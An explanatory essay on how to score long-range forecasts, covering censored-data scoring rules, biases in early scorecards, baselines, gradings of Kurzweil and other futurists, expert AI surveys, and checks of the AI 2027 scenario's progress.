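An open forecast about AI has the same structure as a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive. The researchers know that each survivor will die after the study ends, but not when. Statisticians call this right-censoring and deal with it using a branch of statistics called survival analysis.

In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring only what a forecast implied up to the date of checking. Suppose nothing has arrived by the start of 2030. The cautious forecaster, who had given arrival a 50% chance by that date, scores 0.42 years, and the bold one scores 3 years. Someone who had predicted 2060 and someone who had said "never" both score 0. Their forecasts differ only about dates after 2030, so nobody can score that difference yet.

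*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) proves that a score of this kind is strictly proper for dates before the cut-off, meaning that only honest probabilities for those dates achieve the best expected score. Probabilities for later dates do not affect the score.

The cut-off has to be the same whether or not the event has happened. In the version of the CRPS that Avati and colleagues designed for open cases, the integral stops at the date of checking if the event hasn't happened, but continues to the end of the forecast if it has. If the forecast is checked in 2030, later dates count only when the event has already arrived. A forecaster can exploit this by giving honest probabilities up to the date of checking and then claiming that arrival is certain by the next day. Avati and colleagues believed their score was proper, but *Survival Regression with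 Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) showed that it isn't in general.

Records of different technologies may also end at different times. One company might stop publishing its robot figures in 2028 while a government survey continues until 2032. Jonkers and colleagues handle this by giving less weight to dates that the records were unlikely to reach. In simulations where they knew the true probabilities, their scores ranked the true forecast first. Some other methods, which calculate the weights from the forecast being scored, could rank a worse forecast above the true one.

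The correction assumes that, once the grader has allowed for known differences between cases, records end for reasons unrelated to the event. This may well be false for AI records. If a company stops publishing because its robots aren't selling, its silence is evidence that robots are spreading slowly, but the weights don't reflect that evidence.

### Why early scorecards mislead

Many scorecards leave out open forecasts. Suppose a group makes 100 forecasts at the start of 2025, each that some event will happen by 2035, and half of them come true, five each year. By the start of 2030, 25 have come true. The other 75 are still open, and none can count as a miss until 2035. A scorecard that leaves them out will therefore show the group as 100% accurate in 2030, though its final record will be 50%.

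This scorecard also gives the worse forecaster the better score. Someone who gave every event a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01 on the 25 resolved forecasts, while someone who gave each event 50%, which was exactly right, has 0.25. Once all 100 have resolved, the first forecaster's score is 0.41 and the second's is still 0.25. Counting the open forecasts as misses doesn't solve the problem, because the 2030 record would then show 25% of the events happening instead of 50%.

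No-earlier-than forecasts, such as Brooks's about driverless taxis, can by contrast be proved wrong early but can't be proved right until the date arrives. A sceptic who forecast that each of the same 100 events would not happen before 2035 would have 25 misses and no hits in 2030, and would also finish at 50% in 2035. If a grader in 2030 marks the 75 open forecasts "correct so far", the sceptic's record becomes 75%, which is too high.

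Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each one. At every check before the last deadline, the resolved events had happened more often than forecast, so even perfect forecasts looked too low. Lehmann found the same bias in real data, using 2,018 resolved Metaculus events collected in August 2024. Of these, 35 (1.7%) had deadlines that hadn't yet passed, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the share of events that happened at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points.

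To fix this, Lehmann proposes including a forecast only if its original deadline has passed, even if it resolved years ago. For the 100 forecasts, that means waiting until 2035. If the forecasters had given a probability for each year, a grader could use the cut-off score in 2030 instead.

The bias can change conclusions about AI. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dillon found that 7 of 41 questions about the date of an AI development had resolved, and that 6 of those 7 developments had come earlier than forecast. This suggested that AI was progressing faster than people expected. Dillon then looked at all 41 questions, including the open ones, and found 11 that forecasters had given at least a 25% chance of resolving by that time. Even on the lowest reading of those chances, about six should have resolved,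 but only four had. This was weak evidence that AI was progressing more slowly than expected, and one comment thread suggested that a fifth question should have been resolved too.

This problem affects long-range forecasts most, because so few of them have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term. Those outcomes can show who was good at short-term forecasting, but the tournament's forecasts about the distant future have not yet resolved.

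### How early scoring can change the forecasts

Forecasters who know they will be scored as soon as an event happens may report a probability they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening by 2035, with half of that chance before 2030, and cares twice as much about a score received before 2030 as about a later one. Hoga and Lehmann's formula gives 60% as the best probability to report. They prove a similar result for the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS): an impatient forecaster does best by moving probability to earlier dates.

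They looked for this effect on Metaculus, which awards points soon after a question resolves. They compared 775 events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among events that forecasters gave a 25% chance, 23.2% of those with a fixed date happened, but only 17.1% of the others. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each of 202 forecasters' record on one kind of event with the same person's record on the other.

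Hoga and Lehmann think impatience is the cause, and they note that forecasters erred in the opposite direction when the question was whether something would *not* happen. That rules out a general tendency to answer "yes", but forecasters who sincerely expect things to happen sooner than they do would also give "it won't happen" too low a probability. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* also found that users of Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, overestimated the chance of a positive resolution, which fits either explanation. Under both, a forecast probability that some breakthrough will happen by a deadline is probably a little too high.

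Metaculus already guards against a related trick. On the question of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, a forecaster could say almost 100% at first, because only a "yes" can resolve the question early, and lower the figure near the deadline. Metaculus therefore averages each score over the whole period the question was due to stay open and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. But forecasters still receive their points early if the event happens early, so an impatient forecaster still has a reason to exaggerate its probability. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and to give out all the scores on that date.

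### Comparing a score with a baseline

Ten rain forecasts in Brier's 1950 paper scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. That was much better than giving the same probability every time. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so always forecasting 30% would have scored 0.42. A forecaster wouldn't know that exact rate in advance, so Brier also tried 20%, an estimate that past weather records might suggest, and got 0.44.

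Dillon found that the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.2027 on 41 yes-or-no questions about AI progress. Only 11 of the 41 developments happened, so a forecaster who said 27% every time would have done better, with a score of 0.196. The 27% is chosen in hindsight, but any constant guess between about 19% and 35% would have done at least as well as the community. The community did beat the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%, but most of that advantage could have come from knowing that AI developments usually miss their deadlines.

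The 50% baseline is fairer when about half the events happen. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports a Brier score of 0.217 for Open Philanthropy staff's predictions about the grants they recommend. About 51% of the scored predictions came true, so always saying 50% was a fair baseline, and the staff's score was about 13% better. This improvement is less certain than it looks, because staff usually graded their own predictions and had marked only 743 of 2,850 as true or false.

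A baseline is harder to find for dates. Muehlhauser points out that Philip Tetlock could calculate how well random guesses would do because his questions offered a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. The question "When will AGI arrive?" has no such set. Metaculus uses a baseline that spreads probability evenly over the question's range, but someone has to choose the range. If a machine arrives in 2030, an even spread over 2025–2035 scores 0.83 years, while an even spread over 2025–2125 scores 28.6, which almost anyone could beat.

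A more demanding baseline gives anything that hasn't arrived yet the same chance of arriving each year. The table compares this baseline, set at 10% a year, with the two forecasts for 2025–2035.

| Forecast made at the start of 2025 | CRPS if the ruling is 2027 | CRPS if the ruling is 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 2025–2035 | 1.73 years | 0.83 years |
| "2027", with no range | 0 years | 3 years |
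| Baseline: 10% chance each year | 3.14 years | 1.97 years |

The even spread beats the baseline under both rulings, so we can conclude that this forecaster did better than a simple rule without settling the dispute. The bold forecaster beats the baseline only if the arrival came before early 2029. The choice of 10% is also debatable, and a grader should justify it with something known in 2025, such as how often similar technologies had arrived.

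### When five years early is a small mistake

Suppose someone predicted in 1985 that a machine would arrive in 2025, and it arrived in 2030. The forecast was five years early, with a predicted wait of 40 years and a true wait of 45. Someone who predicts in 2025 that a machine will arrive in 2030 is also five years early if it arrives in 2035, but has predicted only half the true wait.

Avati and colleagues offer a measure that reflects this difference. It averages, over all ratios, the probability that a forecast placed within each ratio of the true waiting time. For a forecast of a single date, the result is the ratio between the predicted and actual waits, where 1 is perfect. The 1985 forecast gets 0.89, the 2025 forecast gets 0.5, and Herbert Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion gets 0.25. The ratio describes an error well, but it is a poor way to reward forecasters because, like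 the points in the die example, it gives the best average result to people who exaggerate, in this case by putting all their probability on one date.

If a forecaster gave a range, the grader can also work out how large an error the forecaster expected. When the probability is spread evenly over the range, the expected CRPS is one sixth of the range's width. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 spreads the probability evenly over 2025–2065 and the machine arrives in 2050. The score is 3.96 years, better than the expected 6.67. Another forecaster spreads the probability evenly over 2029–2031, and the machine arrives in 2035. The score is 4.67 years, fourteen times the expected 0.33. Both ranges were centered five years too early, but only the second forecaster showed bad judgment, by being far too confident.

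Forecasters can't avoid a bad score by making the range enormous. A forecast spread evenly over the thousand years from 2025 would score 309 years for the machine that arrived in 2050.

### A procedure for disputed dates

1. List the dates that a reasonable grader could defend, including "not yet" if it is one of them. Use readings of the forecast that someone wrote down before looking at the outcome.
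2. Write the forecast as a probability for each deadline. If the forecaster gave only a year, use the error in years, which is the same as the CRPS.
3. If any forecast is still open, choose one cut-off date and apply it to every forecast, whether or not the event has happened.
4. Score the forecast and a baseline under each date on the list.
5. Report the lowest and highest scores, and say whether any change of date would alter who did better.

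In the table, the cautious forecaster scored between 0.83 and 1.73 years and beat the baseline under either ruling. The bold forecaster scored between 0 and 3 years. Nobody can say which of them did better without first deciding whether the arrival year was 2027 or 2030.

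## Grading a whole set of written predictions

A Brier score needs a probability, and people who write books about the future rarely give one. They say that something will happen, so a checker can only count how often they were right. That count can vary widely. Published figures for the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later decades, range from about 3% to 94% correct.

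### From a book to a list of verdicts

A checker starts by choosing a text and listing every prediction in it, but it isn't always clear what counts as a prediction. In a large collection of predictions by science-fiction writers, one writer asked whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. A grader marked the entry "unambiguously right", although it is a string of questions and no outcome could have made it wrong.

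The next step is to split sentences that make more than one claim. Kurzweil wrote of 2009, "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and added that local roads were still mostly conventional. A volunteer who graded both claims marked the first false and the second true. The passage counts as one hit out of two if the checker splits it, and as a miss otherwise. Splitting can also turn one mistake into four misses, when three claims depend on a fourth that fails. A checker can note which claims depend on each other and report a second result that counts each group once.

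Each claim then needs a fixed interpretation and a deadline that includes any grace period. Stuart Armstrong, who organised two gradings of Kurzweil's predictions, asked the first group of graders to work out what a word like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and to give no benefit of the doubt. His test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

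Several people should grade the list without seeing one another's answers, each in a different random order, so that those who stop early don't all leave out the same predictions. The checker can then measure how far they agree. The percentage of matching verdicts is misleading when most predictions failed. Two graders who each mark 80% of a list false at random will still agree on 68% of it (64% where both say false and 4% where both say true). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

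kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two graders agreed on 80% of the list, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Graders need a separate column for how difficult each prediction was. Armstrong told his graders to mark "Computers will get faster" as true, which it is, but it was easy to predict. The best guide to difficulty is what other people expected at the time. One reader of Armstrong's results remembered that, as a high-school student, he had marked in the margins of Kurzweil's book which predictions he agreed with. If he still has the book, his notes are a rare record of what someone else expected at the time.

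The checker should publish the whole sheet, including the original text and every verdict, so that others can recount the results under different rules.

### Two gradings of Kurzweil

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them until 2011 to come true. Nine volunteers graded the statements on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". One volunteer graded all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the judgements, but giving each grader equal weight made little difference to the results.

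In 2020 Armstrong did the same for the predictions about 2019, with 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 sent back answers, and 24 of those graded the whole list.

| Verdict on Kurzweil's statements about 2019 | Share of 3,078 judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Kurzweil's hit rate is 12% if only judgements of "true" count as hits, and 24% if "weakly true" counts too. It rises to about 26% if the checker also drops the 9% of judgements that were undecided. Dropping them rewards a forecaster for being vague, so 24% is the better of the two lenient figures.

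All three figures count individual judgements, so a statement that divides the graders adds to every row of the table. The programmer Dan Luu used Armstrong's published data to calculate the average verdict on each statement. Only three of the 105 averaged closer to "true" than to "weakly true", which would make the hit rate 3%. But averaging pulls verdicts towards the middle, so it also reduces the number of clear misses. Only 32 statements, or 30%, averaged close to "false", although 52% of the individual judgements were "false". The 3% is therefore best quoted with the 30%. A count of the statements that most graders marked true or weakly true would be easier to interpret than either.

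Armstrong measured agreement by the standard deviation of the verdicts on each statement, with "true" as 1 and "false" as 5. This measure would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the verdicts were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the graders said "true" and half said "false". The average was 0.97, so the graders agreed moderately well. They were unanimous on five statements, all judged false and all about technologies such as three-dimensional phone calls and convincing artificial touch. Those five are nearly the same mistake, but counting them as one would cut the share of "false" judgements only from 52% to about 50%, so they don't explain the poor result.

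The graders disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". A grader thinking of American universities and one thinking of poor rural schools could both be right about the facts. The graders gave their highest accuracy rating to the statement that the "human underclass" would still be an issue. Armstrong defends this prediction as less obvious in 1999 than it sounds now, but it gives little evidence of Kurzweil's ability to foresee technology.

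Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he was right about the technology but early. Readers of the 2020 results turned this into two testable hypotheses. If he is ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029, and if he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, most should be true in 2039. Armstrong points out that many of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so the score will tend to rise anyway. A slightly better score in 2029 would therefore support neither hypothesis.

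### Where the 86% comes from

Kurzweil's own count is far higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that Kurzweil graded 108 predictions for 2009 from the same book. He called 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", three partly correct, two about ten years off and one just wrong. The first two groups make up 102 of the 108, or 94%. In a larger tally of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct, for a total of 86%, the figure often repeated.

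"Essentially correct" means that the event came, or would come, a little late. Without counting those predictions as successes, Kurzweil's rates would still be 82% and 78%, so his leniency about dates explains only a small part of the gap. The way he divided the text can't explain it either. If all 102 of his successes were correct in every part, each would add at least one true statement to Armstrong's longer list. Assuming the two lists cover the same passages, at least 102 of the 172 statements (59%) would then be true, but the volunteers rated 42% true.

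Most of the gap seems to come from disagreement over what ordinary words mean. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he maintained that many or most chips already were three-dimensional. Rennie cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that three-dimensional chips would have about 25% of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, as late as 2015. Kurzweil also defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by saying that he hadn't claimed they would be common. But pilots were using head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few users are enough, the prediction was already true when he wrote it.

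The choice of grader matters even among people with no stake in the result. A separate group of volunteers, on a website called Youtopia, graded nearly all of the same 172 statements under almost the same instructions. They marked 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Their 30% is 12 points below the other group's 42%, so 42% is only approximate. Kurzweil's figure is more than 50 points above both.

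The score also depends on which predictions are graded. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis repeated the 86% figure in an article that pointed to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded that list and found four correct out of 59, or 7%. The list leaves out one of Kurzweil's best-known successes, a 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000. It also leaves out some bad misses, such as his 2001 claim that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

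Luu was also a very strict grader. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this false because a claim joined by "and" is true only if both parts are. This is logically correct, but neural networks had taken over much of AI by then, and a reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. Grading the two parts separately would have given one hit and one miss.

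Kurzweil replies that his critics misread him, and he wants reviews free of "myopic interpretations of both the words used and the current reality". He has a point about reality, since volunteers may not know that a technology is already in use in some factory or hospital. Misreadings also tend to lower his score, because most random misreadings of a specific prediction make it false. One commenter proposed showing the graders Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and counting how many change their verdict, which would separate ignorance of the facts from disagreement about words. The test would need a control, such as an equally well-argued case against him, because a persuasive defence can also change the minds of graders who had understood him.

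If the graders did misread Kurzweil, that would be partly his own failure, because a prediction is of no use to its audience if it comes true only on a reading they would not have chosen. He says he began studying technological trends because businesses so often fail by getting the timing wrong. As IEEE Spectrum points out, anyone who planned products around his dates for self-driving cars or instant speech translation could have been in trouble.

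### Other futurists, other rules

The large collection that includes the question about sport came from Arb Research, a consultancy. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned it to find out whether long-range predictions deserve any attention. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that people are bad at foreseeing such things. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022), he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions.

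Arb spent about eight weeks searching 475 files of nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, roughly a third of what the three wrote. Contractors marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or ambiguous or a near miss. Arb published the results in a table and offered $5 for every cell it had to correct. Asimov and Clarke each got about half their predictions right, and Heinlein got about 35% right. Most of the predictions looked at least 30 years ahead.

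Arb also rated difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for something no trend pointed to. These ratings matter a good deal for Heinlein, who gets credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. He also wrote both that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two predictions had to be right. But the difficulty ratings are open to dispute. While Karnofsky was writing, Arb lowered one of Clarke's successes from 4 to 3, which took it out of the hardest category, and Karnofsky disagreed.

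Luu objects that Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses along with the ambiguous cases, although a near miss is still a miss. If a writer has 40 predictions right, 40 wrong and 20 near misses, the success rate is 50% without the near misses and 40% when they count as misses. Luu is right, but his own method has weaknesses. In 2022 he graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, working alone and using the strictest reading of each prediction. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for roughly the first half of one book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10%. Luu also left several of Kurzweil's predictions unchecked because he thought the rest had done too badly for the answers to matter. For comparison he picked people he remembered as accurate, which he admits is biased.

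One of those was the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his bets. He mostly bets against other people's wild claims. He won one bet, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by a single month. His record shows good judgment about which bets to take, but someone could match it without foreseeing a new technology.

The most careful panel graded *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists 100 technical innovations as very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright had eight experts from different sciences grade the list independently in 2002. They judged about 45% of it accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated predictions, and months of human hibernation was among the worst. The experts disagreed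 most about vague entries, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Albright's scale is flawed because it combines whether a prediction came true with how difficult it was to make. A grader could choose 1 for a "truly remarkable" prediction that came true, 2 for a good one that came true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong and 5 for absurd. A prediction counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. Suppose two experts give a prediction a 1, five give it a 2 and one gives it a 5. The average is 2.1, so the prediction counts as inaccurate, although seven of the eight experts agreed that it had come true.

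Unusually, Kahn and Wiener said roughly how confident they were, writing that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but finds evidence against this a few pages later in their text, where they list 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means a chance of between 17% and 83%. So they must have thought the 100 main predictions were each more than 83% likely. If they gave each of them 92%, their Brier score would be 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

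| Predictions | Graders | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil on 2009 | 9 volunteers | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Kurzweil on 2019 | 34 volunteers | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Kurzweil, Wikipedia's list | Luu | True exactly as written | 7% |
| Dixon, one book from 1998 | Luu | True exactly as written | 10% |
| Asimov, nonfiction | Arb's contractors | Unambiguously right, near misses left out | About 50% |
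| Heinlein, nonfiction | Arb's contractors | Unambiguously right, near misses left out | About 35% |
| Kahn and Wiener on 2000 | 8 experts | Average of 2 or lower | About 45% |

Different graders scored Asimov and Dixon under different rules, and nobody gave both sets of predictions to the same panel, so this table doesn't show that Asimov was five times as good as Dixon. Results are closer when graders use more similar rules. Armstrong's volunteers called 12% of Kurzweil's 2019 statements simply "true", which is not far from Luu's 7%.

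Even under the same grading rules, some sets of predictions would be harder to get right than others. A futurist who gets 10 of 40 bold predictions right scores 25%, and can raise that to 62% by adding 40 obvious ones that come true. The time spans also differ, from ten years for Kurzweil's first set to thirty or more for Asimov's. Karnofsky concludes that the science-fiction writers' record was mediocre but not hopeless, and Luu that futurists' records are poor. Both are judging how hard the predictions were without a list of what ordinary informed people expected at the time.

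Comparing futurists fairly would mean grading all of them again with the same panel and rules, which is expensive. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried using language models to do the grading, on a single newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's o1 found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. The number of predictions o1 extracted varied from 12 to 17 between runs, and the number an older model extracted varied from 6 to 17, so the denominator of the hit rate was unstable. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so 7 out of 10 overstates how well o1 would have matched Arb on a new article. Models have improved greatly since that trial in early 2025. A better test now would use texts that played no part in writing the instructions, and several human graders to show how often people agree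 with each other.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because every respondent answers the same questions. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. They received 352 replies. For each milestone, the median answer is the year by which the typical respondent gave machines a 50% chance of success.

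Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared these dates with what had happened and had three judges rule on the milestones. He counted six that came before the median date and six that came after, and called the researchers' forecasts "just right". The essay milestone had a median date of 2023, and he dates its arrival to the same year.

His table supports a less favorable verdict, that the researchers had been too optimistic about the near future. It shows six milestones early, two on time and eight late. AI had reached three of the late ones within about a year of the median date, but had still not reached the other five, including laundry and the video game *Angry Birds*. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026. In 2023 a milestone due in 2026 could count as early but not yet as late, which is the bias that Lehmann found in other open forecasts. Without those six,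 two milestones were on time and eight were late.

Two of the early milestones are also doubtful. In his first table, Alexander says that AI learned to build a three-dimensional model from a video in 2021 and to transcribe varied accents as well as a person in 2022, but his later tables list both as not yet achieved.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly different respondents, and the results were much worse. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the new median dates. Some of this is the same bias, since hardly any of the new dates had come due. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If their ranges had been right, only about three of all 32 milestones should have arrived that early. AI had already reached three of the milestones before the survey went out. The judges agreed that a program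 had met the poker milestone in 2019, yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2027.

Respondents might have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about something already done, and so read the question as harder than it was. Alexander checked this by looking at milestones met after the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years, so they were badly wrong even about milestones that hadn't been met when they answered.

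His explanation is that many respondents don't forecast a date. They choose a number of years that sounds right, such as six for something hard but not impossible, and would choose the same number whenever someone asked. If so, the answers given in 2016 could look prescient and those given in 2022 foolish, although the method was the same. Between the surveys, respondents who always gave the same number of years would have moved their dates six years later, and respondents who were forecasting a fixed date and had learned nothing new wouldn't have moved them. The typical milestone moved three years. The first survey had another sign of guesswork. Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was 2138.

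The largest surprise since 2023 has been in mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would match the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard university contest, was 2051. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026, which suggests that AI has reached that level, though FrontierMath tests final answers while Putnam judges mark written proofs. The forecast for proving new theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066. If mathematicians confirm OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, that forecast will have been forty years too late. The 2022 survey's dates for the two milestones were closer, at 2027 and 2037.

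Median forecasts from 2016 placed twelve other milestones that were still open in 2023 between 2023 and 2026. There is a good case that AI now translates as well as a fluent amateur and reads a passage aloud like a person. Grading others depends on someone arranging a test, such as having a robot assemble any Lego set from its instructions or asking listeners to tell a machine's song from one by Taylor Swift.

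The 2016 survey also asked for the chance that AI would reach each milestone by 2026. Once that year is over, a panel can decide which of the 32 milestones AI had reached as of a single date and give each forecast a Brier score.

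## Checking a long-range forecast before its date

The 2016 survey's forecasts for 2026 are almost due, but a forecast for 2045 won't be due for almost two decades. People who have to act on it want to know now whether to believe it. They can compare events so far with the path the forecaster described, look at shorter-range forecasts that bear on the long one, or test how well the forecaster predicts the views of other skilled people. Each method gives an early answer, but assumes something about how the next few years are connected to the distant ones.

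### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional company automates its own programming and then, during 2027, builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nobody could check that ending in early 2026, but the scenario also included predicted figures for 2025, which the group graded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

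The check expressed each result as a share of the predicted pace. Suppose the scenario has some measure rising from 10 to 50 over a year, and the measure actually reaches 36. It has risen 26 of the predicted 40 points, or 65% of the pace. If the predicted path is a straight line, comparing times gives the same answer, because the line reaches 36 after 65% of the year. But if the path grows by a constant percentage each month, it doesn't reach 36 until about 80% of the year has passed, so comparing times gives 80% of the pace. The answer can therefore depend on the shape of the predicted path between its two endpoints.

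The table gives three of the results for 2025. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems taken from real software projects.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

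The programming score rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or 19% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's valuation started at $300 billion in April and took six months to rise as much as the scenario predicted it would in two, or a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

To combine such different results, the group sorted them into categories, such as compute (the computing power available for AI), and averaged the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, and the group summarised it as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions had an average of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which grew mostly as predicted. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%. The group prefers the lower figure because it is less sure how capable AI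 will be with a given amount of compute than how much compute there will be. That is sensible, but someone who thinks compute drives everything else could defend 75%.

The group then used the 65% to move the scenario's dates. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which puts the start of the final stage in December 2027. The end of 2027 becomes mid-2029. This assumes progress will stay at 65% of the predicted pace, which the group doubted. It expected compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and its own model put the final stage between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

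Progress can also be behind a scenario but ahead of what its writers expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible with that much detail, and every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as written. The scenario follows a model run in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that was 2030. Reaching it in 2030 would mean progress at 34% to 40% of the scenario's pace. At 65% of that pace, AI was behind the published story but well ahead of Lifland's median forecast.

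### What the average can hide

Some of the shortfall came from the group revising its estimate of the starting point. The scenario predicted uplift, the forecasters' term for how much AI speeds up AI companies' software research. Suppose the group believed in April 2025 that AI made this work 1.3 times as fast, predicted 1.5 by the end of the year, and later decided that the true figures were 1.1 in April and 1.3 in December. Uplift would have risen by the predicted 0.2, but comparing the December figure with the original April estimate would show no rise.

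Something close to this happened. The group's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, partly because a trial published after the scenario had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the group's members said the 17% score for uplift was so low mostly for this reason, and that he hadn't been sure how to handle it. It is worth reporting the score both with the original starting estimate, which holds forecasters to what they published, and with a revised one, which measures how fast things changed.

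The group graded itself again in August 2026 and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75%, which would put fully automated programming in mid-2027. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% may have come from a change in the list of predictions rather than from faster AI progress. The group had dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and, with them, the SWE-bench prediction it had badly missed. If three measures stand at 20%, 80% and 95% of the scenario's pace, for example, their average is 65%, and removing the lowest raises it to about 88% without any change in AI. Measuring how much of the rise was real would require grading both dates with the same list.

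Self-grading matters most for the predictions without numbers. The group judged that most of these were on pace, including that AI agents for everyday chores would "struggle to get widespread usage". One reader objected that the scenario has rivals three to nine months behind the leading company, while the group's grading gives a real gap of zero to two months without saying who is leading. The group did mark the section on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, as more of a miss. Its largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. A survey showed no increase, but the group thinks AI has plainly become more prominent and wonders whether it should have picked a different measure. It may be right, but a grader who questions the measure after a miss should look equally hard for faulty measures among the hits.

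An outside check from autumn 2025 was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September, which it counted as one month behind. Since only six months had passed since publication, events were arriving at about 83% of the forecast pace. If that pace continued, an event due at the end of 2027 would come more than six months late.

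Another scorecard avoids estimating pace for claims that are still undecided. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and marks that prediction "open", with 18 months left. But it does judge the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year in AI revenue. The most generous estimate that spring was about $60 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $45 billion. Revenue was behind the sketch on either figure, so the verdict doesn't depend on which one the grader uses.

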